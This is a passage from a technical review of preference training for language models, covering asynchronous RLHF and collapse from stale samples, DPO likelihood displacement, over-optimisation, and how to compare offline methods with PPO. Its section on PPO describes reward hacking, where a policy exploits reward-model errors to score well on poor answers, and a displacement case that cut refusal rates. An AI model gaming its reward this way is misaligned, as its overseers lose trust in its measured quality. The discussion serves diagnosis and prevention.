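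To find out how much staleness does harm, they first varied it in a controlled experiment without asynchronous hardware. They trained models from the Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. A 6.7B "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. It relabelled the preference data used to train a smaller reward model and judged the finished policies against human-written summaries. They could tell when a policy was exploiting the smaller reward model because the policy's scores from the gold model would stop rising.

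In each round, the policy generated N batches of 512 and was then updated N times on them. Each run had 256 updates in total. With N = 1, all data were on-policy. With N = 64, the run had four rounds of generation, and the last update of each round used samples from a policy 63 updates old. Setting N to 256 would have made the sampling entirely offline, as in SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank version.

PPO's win rate fell as N rose. The drop from N = 1 to N = 2 was small, but runs with very stale data did clearly worse. Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against distance from the SFT model, which they estimated from the SFT model's perplexity on the new summaries. The runs for all values of N fell on roughly the same curve, so old data slowed progress along the curve without worsening the trade-off between win rate and drift.

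The choice of loss made a large difference. PPO did best on fresh data but lost much of its win rate on stale data. RLOO also lost much of its win rate, even in a version modified for stale data. Online DPO was the most robust and the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64. To check whether this was because online DPO uses two responses to each prompt, Noukhovitch and colleagues sampled two responses and fine-tuned the policy on the better one, but this method did not keep its win rate either. They suggest that the contrast between the better and the worse response makes online DPO robust. A possible explanation is that the factor βσ(−βh) in its gradient can never exceed β, however much the policy has changed since generating the pair.

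Larger policies were also more robust to old samples. With online DPO and a 410M reward model, a 410M policy ended far from its best result at N = 16 and N = 32, while a 2.8B policy stayed close to its best even at N = 64. A larger reward model let the policy reach the same win rate with less drift, but did not make it more robust to old samples.

Noukhovitch and colleagues then ran the real asynchronous system on four A100s, with one GPU generating and three training. At every model size, its win rate and drift matched those of the synchronous run, and the 2.8B model finished training 25 percent faster. However, the synchronous baseline generated its summaries with the slow transformers library, while the asynchronous system used vLLM. The 25 percent speedup therefore includes the effects of both the faster library and the overlap between generation and training, and this comparison does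 not separate them.

### How much time asynchrony saves

The larger experiments allow a fairer comparison because the synchronous and asynchronous runs both used vLLM on a separate GPU. For the chatbot, Noukhovitch and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 human-written examples, had GPT-4o label pairs of responses, and trained a reward model on those labels. They then ran online DPO with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. GPT-4o preferred the SFT model's answers to human-written ones 31.8 percent of the time. After online DPO, the win rate rose to 57.2 percent for both the synchronous and asynchronous policies. With PPO, it was 53.0 percent for the synchronous policy and 52.6 percent for the asynchronous one.

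They call the asynchronous chatbot run "38% faster". Their main results list compute times of 230 and 142, without a unit, and the difference is 38 percent of the longer time. In a further test, they trained the 1B model Rho on GSM8K, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They call this run "68% faster", but here the time fell from 218 to 129 minutes, which is a saving of 41 percent. The figure of 68 percent compares speeds, not times. On a common scale, the two gains are almost equal:

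| Run | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Time saved | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B chatbot, online DPO, main results | 230 | 142 | 38% | 1.62 |
| 8B chatbot, online DPO, appendix | 213 min | 154 min | 28% | 1.38 |
| 8B chatbot, PPO | 507 min | 446 min | 12% | 1.14 |
| Rho 1B on GSM8K, online DPO | 218 min | 129 min | 41% | 1.69 |

The second row lists chatbots with exactly the same win rates and response lengths as the first, but with different times, which fit the measured steps better. The synchronous run had 233 steps of 54 seconds, or about 209 minutes. With perfect overlap, each step would have taken 33 seconds, for a total of 128 minutes. Generation actually slowed to 26 seconds and training to 39, for a total of 151 minutes. A saving of 28 percent is therefore the safer figure for the chatbot. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the time needed to pass weights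 between GPUs and to a restriction in Python that lets only one thread run at a time.

PPO gained least because it spends most of its time on training. In the online DPO run, generation took about 82 minutes in total. If PPO's generation took about as long, overlapping the two stages perfectly could have saved at most 82 of its 507 minutes, and the actual saving was 61. On GSM8K, the two stages took almost the same time, 12.2 and 12.8 seconds per step, so overlapping them saved much more.

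The chatbot's step times also allow a rough comparison with offline training on the same eight GPUs. If all eight first generated every response and then all eight trained, and both stages scaled perfectly, generation would take 21/8 ≈ 2.6 seconds per step and training 33 × 7/8 ≈ 28.9 seconds, for a total of about 122 minutes. The synchronous run takes 209 minutes and the asynchronous run 151, so asynchrony removes about two thirds of the synchronous run's extra time over offline training. Generation is also a small part of the work when the engine is fast and answers are a few hundred tokens long. It takes only 8 percent of the busy GPU time here, whereas it took as long as training in RRHF's offline runs.

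If generation and training still take unequal times, the developer can use the idle GPUs for extra work. When generation is slower, the training GPUs can make two or three updates on each batch. In the summarisation experiments, this gave the 410M and 1B policies a higher win rate for the same number of samples, but all policies drifted further from the SFT model. When training is slower, the generating GPU can write more responses. Noukhovitch and colleagues sampled four per prompt instead of two and trained on the best and the worst. This doubled the average reward gap within a pair, so they halved both the learning rate and the number of steps. The 2.8B policy drifted more but reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous run, which again used the slower library.

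These results make a one-step lag a reasonable default for preference training. The Tülu 3 team soon used one-step asynchronous RLHF from the open-instruct library. However, Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimised synchronous libraries would probably have outperformed their setup, so later systems offer better evidence of how fast online training can be.

### Long answers and several policy versions

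Much of the later work concerns reasoning models and agents, whose answers vary widely in length. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, report that the longest 1 percent of responses in both their public and production data were over ten times as long as the median. One such response can delay a whole batch. At Meituan, the Chinese company where they work, a strictly synchronous schedule for generation and training would leave most GPUs idle.

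A system can stop the longest responses early and discard them, but then the policy learns mainly from short ones. It can instead interrupt long responses at each update and continue them with the new weights. This keeps the text already generated but mixes text from several policies in one response, and the new policy has to reprocess the earlier text to rebuild the attention cache.

DORA keeps several versions of the policy on the generating GPUs at once. A response always finishes under the version that started it, while new prompts go to the latest version. The system starts more responses than one update needs and begins the update as soon as enough of them are complete. When an old version has only a few responses left, a scheduler gathers them onto fewer GPUs and gives the freed GPUs to the newest version. Their attention cache can move with them because the old version's weights haven't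 changed. A limit on the number of versions keeps the data from getting too old.

In tests with Qwen2.5-32B on 128 GPUs, DORA made generation up to 8.2 times as fast as in synchronous training, but overall throughput rose only 2.12-fold. This gap is expected if training still takes as long as before. For example, if generation makes up 60 percent of a synchronous step, speeding it up 8.2-fold shortens the whole step by a factor of 2.1. DORA's throughput was only 11 percent higher than that of a system that interrupts and resumes responses.

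With at most three versions, DORA's average training reward stayed close to that of the synchronous run for 100 steps. A system with a one-step lag and one that interrupted responses both ended with lower rewards. Hu and colleagues also trained a model with about 500 billion parameters on 4,096 accelerators. In that run, generation was 3.6 times as fast for mathematics and up to 6.2 times as fast for agent tasks.

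Preference training would probably gain less from such a system. DORA's tests cover mathematics and agent tasks, with production responses of up to 64,000 tokens, whereas the chatbot's answers averaged fewer than 300. Short answers leave less idle time for the scheduler to fill, and much of the gain in the chatbot run came from simply overlapping two stages.

The evidence on small lags is also more mixed than the chatbot results suggest. Lu and Luo trained a 1.5B model on GSM8K with two systems. It reached 68.1 percent accuracy with AReaL, an asynchronous system with a lag limit of one step, and 77.6 percent with their own on-policy system, which was also faster. They consider stale data a possible reason for the gap, but the systems differ in other ways, and Noukhovitch and colleagues found no loss from a one-step lag on the same benchmark.

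### When stale data make training collapse

With longer lags, a run may learn more slowly and even lose what it has learned. Three papers from 2026 examine this collapse using tasks with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, so their thresholds may not hold for training with a learned reward model.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trace the problem to the correction for old samples. If an old policy μ wrote a response, an unbiased update multiplies the response's contribution by an importance weight:

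w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

This is a product over all tokens, so small changes add up. If the current policy makes each token just 1 percent more likely than the old one did, the weight is 3.6 for a response of 128 tokens and 145 for one of 500. A few responses can then dominate the whole batch. The effective sample size measures how many responses really count:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

When ten responses have equal weights, the effective sample size (ESS) is 10. If nine have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 20, the ESS drops to about 2, and the update is almost as noisy as one based on two responses.

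In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a falling ESS reliably came before collapse. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with a lag of 10 updates and weights capped at 8, ESS fell first, then the policy moved abruptly away from the one that had generated the data, and finally accuracy dropped. At a lag of 12, most earlier stabilisation methods failed on GSM8K with a 1.5B model. On long tasks where the model could call tools and write up to 12,000 tokens, training with capped weights collapsed at a lag of only 2.

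Their remedy, VCPO, lowers the learning rate whenever ESS falls. The rate is proportional to the square root of ESS, so it halves when ESS drops to a quarter of its on-policy value. VCPO also changes the baseline that it subtracts from the rewards, giving more influence to responses with large weights and large gradients. This baseline makes a step 19 percent longer and uses 14 percent more memory. The method still saved computing time overall:

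| Task | Lag | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | 10 | 143.2 | 89.6 | 38.4% | 41.9% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 10 | 134.4 | 92.8 | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 420.2 | 168.9 | 26.7% | 27.8% |

Huang and colleagues describe the last result as a 2.5-fold speedup, but that figure compares 300 synchronous steps with 220 asynchronous ones. Per step, the speedup is 1.8-fold. The ratios for the other two rows are 1.6 and 1.4. VCPO remained stable up to a lag of 128, but lags above 10 gave no further speedup.

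The number of updates is an incomplete measure of staleness, because the policy moves further in each update when the learning rate is high. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the two together. They trained Llama models on competition mathematics with ordinary GRPO and no extra correction for staleness, and sent new weights to the generating GPUs only after every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The 3B model gave these results:

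| Updates between weight transfers | Highest learning rate that stayed stable | Lowest learning rate that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Runs were stable when the learning rate multiplied by the interval between transfers was at most about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Someone who doubles the interval should therefore roughly halve the learning rate.

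Among the unstable runs, the number of updates before collapse was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ divided by the learning rate, regardless of the interval. This gives 32 updates at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and 320 at 10⁻⁷, so a lower rate can delay a collapse without preventing it. The fit is less exact than it looks, because Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest weight transfer and ran most settings only once. Qwen3-8B followed the same pattern but took twice as many updates to collapse at each rate.

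He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, derive a related result theoretically. In their bound on how quickly training converges, delay appears only through the average of (learning rate × delay)⁴, so again the product matters. They also propose GMC-GRPO, a gentler correction for old samples. Many methods cap or discard each response with a large importance weight. GMC-GRPO instead averages the weights in each group of responses to one prompt and scales down the whole group if the average is above a limit. Suppose four responses have weights of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 4.2, and the limit is 1.2. A method that discards individual responses would lose the fourth. The average is 1.5, so GMC-GRPO multiplies all four weights by 0.8, which keeps their proportions.

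With a simulated delay of 128 updates, plain GRPO brought Qwen3-1.7B to 35.3 percent on MATH-500. TIC-GRPO, which discards individual responses, reached 55.4 percent, and GMC-GRPO reached 59.0 percent. Without delay, all three methods ended at about the same level. In another test by He and colleagues, the delay depended on the length of each response and averaged about 140 updates. Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 43.6 percent with VCPO and 59.6 percent with GMC-GRPO. VCPO was stable at a lag of 128 in Huang and colleagues' own tests, so a method that copes with long delays in one setup may need new tuning, or fail, in another.

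The thresholds from the mathematics experiments don't carry over to the summarisation experiments either. At N = 64, Noukhovitch and colleagues started with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the product of interval and learning rate was initially about 60 times the level at which the Llama models collapsed. Yet the 2.8B policy with online DPO came close to its best result. Their summaries had at most 128 tokens, their learning rate declined during the run, and online DPO uses no importance weights that could grow out of control. Any of these differences could matter, but no experiment has tested them separately.

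A developer who trains on learned preferences should therefore begin with a lag of one update and lengthen it only if GPUs are still idle. If they need a longer lag, they should lower the learning rate in proportion and run the trial for as long as the planned training, because an early rise in reward doesn't prove that training is stable. In Song and colleagues' runs with 32 updates between transfers, training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ collapsed only after 320 updates, so a 200-update trial would have missed it.

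## Keeping training stable

Stable preference training can mean that the loss settles, that runs with different seeds or settings give similar results, or that the policy doesn't get worse with further training. With offline methods, the loss usually settles because they fit a fixed dataset, as SFT does. PPO's loss is harder to interpret because the responses and the value model's predictions change throughout the run. But an offline loss can keep falling while answers grow longer, good answers become less likely and quality declines.

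### Answers that keep getting longer

When Zhao and colleagues trained SLiC-HF directly on human-labelled pairs, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and never reached a stable length. The sample-and-rank version converged reliably with the same loss function, which suggests that the data caused the problem. They suspect the direct version was unstable because other models had written the summaries it trained on.

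One plausible mechanism is that the policy makes the token that ends a summary less likely at every position, which shifts probability from short summaries to long ones. This lowers the loss on every pair in which people preferred the longer summary. The preferred summaries were also longer than the SFT model's typical output, since fine-tuning on them raised the average length of its summaries from 23.6 to 31.2 words.

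Sampling from the SFT model stopped the runaway growth, but the summaries still averaged 38.0 words. In the direct version, summaries from the checkpoint the ranking model rated highest averaged 41.0 words. The PPO system's summaries also grew, from 24.6 words after SFT to 33.0. Some growth is therefore normal on both routes, but it is a concern when length keeps rising after the win rate has stopped improving. Developers can then change the data, pick an earlier checkpoint or use a length-normalised loss. At the best settings Ahrabian and colleagues found, LN-DPO's answers were 16 percent shorter than DPO's.

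### Preferred responses that become less likely

DPO rewards only the gap between two responses, so the preferred response can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The example pair used earlier to compare losses shows how it can happen, with β = 0.1:

| Stage | Log-probability, better response | Log-probability, worse response | h | DPO loss |
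|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −37 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Healthy change | −40 | −38 | 3 | 0.554 |
| Displacement | −47 | −52 | 10 | 0.313 |

In the last row, the better response is about 150 times less likely than before training, yet the loss is the lowest of the three. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured this pattern in a 410M Pythia model trained on dialogues. The average log-probability fell by 11.90 for preferred responses and by 26.35 for rejected ones, so the margin between them grew by 14.45. It also fell by 27.55 for unrelated responses, but rose by 5.85 for the outputs that were already most likely under the model.

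Razin and colleagues reproduced displacement with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to harmless variants such as "yes". Using IPO instead of DPO gave similar results.

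The cause is how a language model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a vector, called the hidden state, and multiplies this by a vector for each possible next token to get that token's score. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and on one dimension "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden state towards "Yes". A step of 1 raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers "No" by 1 and "Never" by 2. "No" has therefore risen relative to "Never", but "Yes" has risen relative to both.

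Similar responses are therefore risky pairs. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and the rejected response, then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score means that the model treats the two responses in a pair as more alike. Among models trained on groups of 512 pairs, those trained on higher-scoring groups always showed more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

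Displacement made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests when Razin and colleagues tried to train them to refuse more. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself and ranked refusals above compliance. For more than 70 percent of the requests, both answers were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 33.4 percent of the training requests, down from 74.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8 percent, down from 80.5 percent. Sampling from the starting model, which helped against length growth, can therefore cause displacement if the samples are too similar.

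Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rates, but the rates fell again when more than 15 percent of the pairs were kept. Adding an SFT term on the preferred response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than strict filtering did. SLiC-HF and RRHF already include such a term.

### When displacement matters

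The probability of the preferred responses can fall while the model improves. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers often run SFT on the preferred responses first. The average of log(π / π_ref) over those responses is then roughly −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which starts at zero and must fall as the policy changes. In the paper's experiments, win rates first rose as the preferred responses became less likely, then declined.

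A few tokens can also cause most of the fall in a preferred response's probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities before and after DPO. Most log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the most affected token in a response typically lost about 10. A drop of 10 in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the policy would still write the rest of it. This helps explain why DPO often improves answers despite displacement. Lambert considers the practical effect of displacement uncertain. Developers should therefore sample answers to see what has replaced the preferred responses, especially after safety training.

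Several newer losses try to prevent the fall. Mouiche and Bahi compared some of them on the 410M model, with changes in log-probability measured from the SFT model:

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after extended SFT | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
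| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term for all pairs according to a schedule. Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets. Gate-DPO, which Mouiche and Bahi propose, weakens the rejected term only for responses that are already unlikely. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by

g = σ(50 × (p − 0.1))

where p is the typical token probability of the rejected response. At p = 0.2, the gate is 0.99 and changes almost nothing. At 0.1 it is 0.5, and at 0.02 only 0.02, so training stops pushing down a response that the policy would hardly ever write.

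Im and colleagues instead add a penalty when the pair's total probability changes:

λ × (log((p_w + p_l) / (p_w,ref + p_l,ref)))²

Here p is again the typical token probability, under the policy in the numerator and the reference model in the denominator. In the example pair, the penalty is 0.005λ for the healthy change and 0.14λ for the displacement, about 30 times as much. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the penalty produced relative improvements of more than 20 percent in AlpacaEval 2 scores and more than 9 percent on general benchmarks.

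Other remedies change how training uses each pair. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) introduces MixDPO, which moves difficult pairs to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead of discarding them. The paper reports that this worked better on Llama-3-8B than Cal-DPO or DPO with an added SFT term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) looks for small weight changes that both raise the preferred response's probability and lower the rejected one's.

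Reducing displacement, the fall in preferred answers' probability during training, does not guarantee better answers. Cal-DPO reversed this fall in Mouiche and Bahi's test but scored below DPO on Arena-Hard in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison. A developer could start by removing pairs whose two answers are nearly identical and adding an SFT term to the loss, then try a newer loss if sampled answers still get worse.

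### Quality that declines without a reward model

Over-optimisation means that further training improves the measure being optimised but not the true quality of the answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a gold reward model in place of human judges and trained a proxy reward model on its labels. Optimising too hard against the proxy lowered the gold score, both with reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of n samples. Noukhovitch and colleagues later also used a gold reward model in place of human judges.

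DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern, with win rates rising and then falling as the policies moved further from the reference model. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC with a reference model, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset to determine the win rates. With a small β, most runs of the 6.9B model peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

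They fitted the results with a formula that Gao and colleagues had developed for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constants a and b depend on the setup. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b), so by this formula a policy that moves 2.7 times as far as the best one has no gain left. The exact curve is uncertain because a quadratic in d fitted about equally well and each win rate came from only 256 prompts.

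Models trained with IPO and larger models were less prone to the decline. A length penalty changed the balance between win rate and drift but did not prevent the decline. Within each model size, neither the training loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly predicted the win rate, so neither was useful for anticipating the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues blame the small number of comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the dataset contains one comparison favoring y₁ over y₂ and one favoring y₂ over y₁. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy does too. The policy can give them 50 percent each, or 1 percent each and the remaining 98 percent to the unjudged y₃. Real datasets leave almost all possible responses unjudged. In a toy experiment with a single preference,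 DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to unseen responses.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain why DPO's own restraint weakens during training. When h is small, the loss is approximately

log 2 − βh/2 + β²h²/8

The middle term widens the gap between the responses. The last term acts like a KL penalty, but only if the responses come from the current policy. In offline training, they come from the reference model, so the term restrains the policy's own outputs less as the policy changes.

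Their remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by the product of the two responses' probability ratios, π / π_ref, up to a maximum. If the log-probabilities have fallen by 5 and 15, as in the displacement example, the weight is e^(−20), or about two billionths. The pair then has almost no effect on training, which is similar to stopping early. On summarisation with a 3B Llama model and β = 0.01, most earlier remedies, including DPO with an SFT term, peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined, while IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.1 percent for DPO and 66.5 percent for DPO with an SFT term. An SFT term can therefore help against displacement without preventing over-optimisation.

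Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) connect the two problems in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. The KL penalty sums π_ref × t log t over all possible responses, where t = π / π_ref. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the total is smallest when t = 1 everywhere. But they prove that DPO's loss also fits an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. For a single response, t log t is smallest at t = 1/e ≈ 0.37, so this penalty favours lowering the probability of both responses in a pair. Their loss, SquaredPO, instead uses (log t)²/2, which is smallest at t = 1.

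They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with LoRA and β = 0.01. GPT-4 compared each policy with the model before preference training:

| Passes over the data | DPO | χPO, which adds a stronger penalty | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.63 percent of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass, compared with 4.21 percent under SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented the decline, but its win rate never rose much above 50 percent, so the experiment shows little benefit from training. The DPO results are a reason to test earlier checkpoints when using TRL's default of three passes.

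### What goes wrong in PPO

PPO has its own form of over-optimisation, called reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores for poor answers. Rafailov and colleagues blame reward models that score unfamiliar responses unreliably or have learned to favour a feature, such as length, that merely tends to accompany good answers. The sign to watch for is a reward-model score that keeps rising while an independent judge's ratings stall or fall. A developer can then go back to an earlier checkpoint, raise β, or retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's new responses.

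The KL penalty discourages the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors but cannot rule it out. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer by 2 points and β is 0.05, moving the policy towards that kind of answer still increases the training objective as long as the KL divergence grows by less than 2/0.05 = 40.

A few large updates can also make the divergence jump. PPO's clipping doesn't move a token's probability back once it has changed too much, and updates to other tokens can push it further. High learning rates and many passes over one batch make such jumps more likely, as do the old samples that cause the collapses in asynchronous training. The obvious remedy is to lower the learning rate or make fewer passes. The true KL divergence can't be negative, so an estimate that stays clearly below zero suggests a software error. The generation engine is probably sampling from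 a different distribution than the one the training code evaluates.

Errors in the value model can also push an update in the wrong direction. Suppose a partial response will earn 0.8 on average, but the value model predicts 1.5. If the finished response earns 1.0, its advantage is −0.5 instead of +0.2, so the update makes its tokens less likely even though it did better than average. These errors add noise but cancel out over many samples if the code only subtracts predictions from final rewards. Most PPO systems also use later predictions as a substitute for the final reward, and then the errors don't cancel out.

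A developer can detect this by comparing the variance of the prediction errors with the variance of the rewards. If the errors vary as much as the rewards, the value model is no better than a constant guess. Training the value model before the policy starts to change can help. RLOO and GRPO avoid the problem by dropping the value model, but they are still vulnerable to reward hacking.

### How sensitive training is to settings

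Raheja and Pochhi call PPO "notoriously unstable" and say it needs careful tuning. Zhao and colleagues compared SLiC-HF with summaries from an existing system instead of training their own, because they considered PPO difficult to implement correctly. PPO has more settings to tune. Besides β and the policy's learning rate, a developer must choose the clipping range, the number of passes over each batch, the value model's learning rate and how to blend its predictions.

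DPO has fewer settings than PPO but is still sensitive to them, as tuning experiments by Ahrabian and colleagues and by Mahadik and colleagues showed. In Ahrabian and colleagues' tests, DPO even at its best drifted further than two of its variants, with a KL divergence of 55, compared with about 41 for LN-DPO and 44 for SimPO. Neither study included PPO, so they don't show whether DPO or PPO works across a wider range of settings.

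Lambert thinks β is in many ways easier to tune in DPO than in online training, because it fixes the distance between the reference model and the ideal policy. But training doesn't stop when the model reaches that distance. With β fixed, the KL divergence in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments rose almost continuously during the first pass through the data. The number of updates therefore needs as much attention as β.

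One small comparison favours online training. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) varied β for a model that adjusts sound through conversation and must answer in a strict format. On unfamiliar prompts, GRPO followed the format every time, even with β = 0, while DPO failed at low values of β. Online training can penalise a malformed answer as soon as the policy produces one, but an offline dataset may contain no example of that mistake. The task is too narrow to settle how the methods compare on ordinary chat.

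Random seeds seem to matter less than settings. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on dialogues, DPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across three seeds, and no method had one above 1.5. Policies with similar scores can still differ, however. When Rafailov and colleagues repeated their toy experiment with the same single preference, DPO spread probability over the unseen responses differently each time.

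### What to monitor

Quality can peak within the first third of the data, so a developer should save and test checkpoints about every 10 percent of the first pass. The model that judges the checkpoints should be different from the one that ranked the data or supplied the rewards.

| Quantity | Healthy pattern | Warning pattern | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate with an independent judge | Rises, then levels off | Falls at two checkpoints in a row | Return to the best checkpoint; train for less time or with a larger β |
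| Answer length | Levels off | Keeps rising while the win rate stalls | Rank samples from the SFT model; try a length-normalised loss |
| Log-probability of preferred responses | Steady or slightly lower | Falls steeply along with that of rejected responses | Read sampled answers; remove similar pairs; add an SFT term |
| Refusals and output format | Steady or improving | Any clear drop | Stop; look for pairs with two answers of the same kind |
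| KL divergence, measured on new samples | Rises slowly | Jumps, or rises without a better win rate | Lower the learning rate; raise β |
| Reward-model score (online only) | Rises with the judge's ratings | Rises while they stall or fall | Return to an earlier checkpoint; retrain the reward model |
| Value-model error (PPO only) | Varies much less than the rewards | Varies as much as the rewards | Train the value model first, or switch to RLOO or GRPO |

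## Testing quality against reward-model RLHF

Offline training saves memory and computation, but published comparisons disagree sharply on whether the finished policy answers as well as one trained with a reward model in the loop. In some, an offline method beats PPO, and in one, DPO solves none of the test problems. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up their tests.

### What a fair test holds equal

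A fair comparison holds six things equal, and each of them can distort the result when it differs:

| Held equal | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Starting model | The better SFT model wins, whatever the method |
| Preference data | One method learns from more or better judgments |
| Tuning effort | The method that the researchers know best, or invented, wins |
| Computation | Extra samples or updates look like a better algorithm |
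| Response length | The judge rewards longer answers |
| A judge independent of the training signal | A policy that exploits its reward model's errors scores well |

If both methods get the same human preference labels and the online method trains its reward model on them, the test compares two complete pipelines. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a method with its own reward model, argues that such a method should instead be compared with PPO using the same reward model, prompts and budget for generated responses. This narrower test isolates the effect of the policy's training algorithm.

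An independent judge is the hardest condition to meet, because human raters are expensive. In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a gold reward model with 340 billion parameters both to label the training pairs and to score the finished policies, so the test directly measures how well each method learns the preferences behind its data. All policies of one size started from the same SFT model. They chose settings on one set of 1,024 prompts and tested on another. In a first trial, this design clearly separated policies trained on two sets of prompts, while their scores on MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark, varied too much to show a difference. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also scores its policies with a gold reward model. People may still disagree with a gold reward model, so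 tests with human raters remain valuable.

A win rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points with 100 comparisons and about 3 points with 1,000. The training loss can't replace any of this testing. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that there is no theoretical guarantee of how much a lower DPO loss raises the expected reward.

### The 2023 claims of parity

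Zhao and colleagues asked human raters to compare SLiC-HF's summaries with those of the PPO system from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Three people judged each pair. The raters also compared the two SFT models from which the systems had started:

| Zhao and colleagues' system | OpenAI's system | Raters preferring the first | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 56% | 23.7 and 24.6 |
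| SLiC-HF with the reward model | PPO | 56% | 38.4 and 33.0 |
| SLiC-HF with the ranking model | PPO | 66% | 36.9 and 33.0 |

Only the last result was statistically significant. The comparison's main strength is that people judged the summaries, but few conditions were equal for the two methods. SLiC-HF's policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters, while OpenAI's had 6 billion and a different design. Zhao and colleagues used stored PPO summaries, so nobody tuned PPO for this test.

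The first two rows suggest that PPO and SLiC-HF with the reward model improved their starting models by similar amounts, because the raters' preference was 56 percent both before and after training. With the ranking model, the preference was 10 points higher. The ranking model had 11 billion parameters and OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion, although Zhao and colleagues report that the two were similarly accurate on human judgments.

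Length could explain the rest of SLiC-HF's advantage, since its summaries were 12 to 16 percent longer than PPO's and the two systems did about equally well when the researchers controlled for length. The result therefore suggests that SLiC-HF matches one existing PPO system. That is still impressive, because SLiC-HF's policy had an eighth of the parameters.

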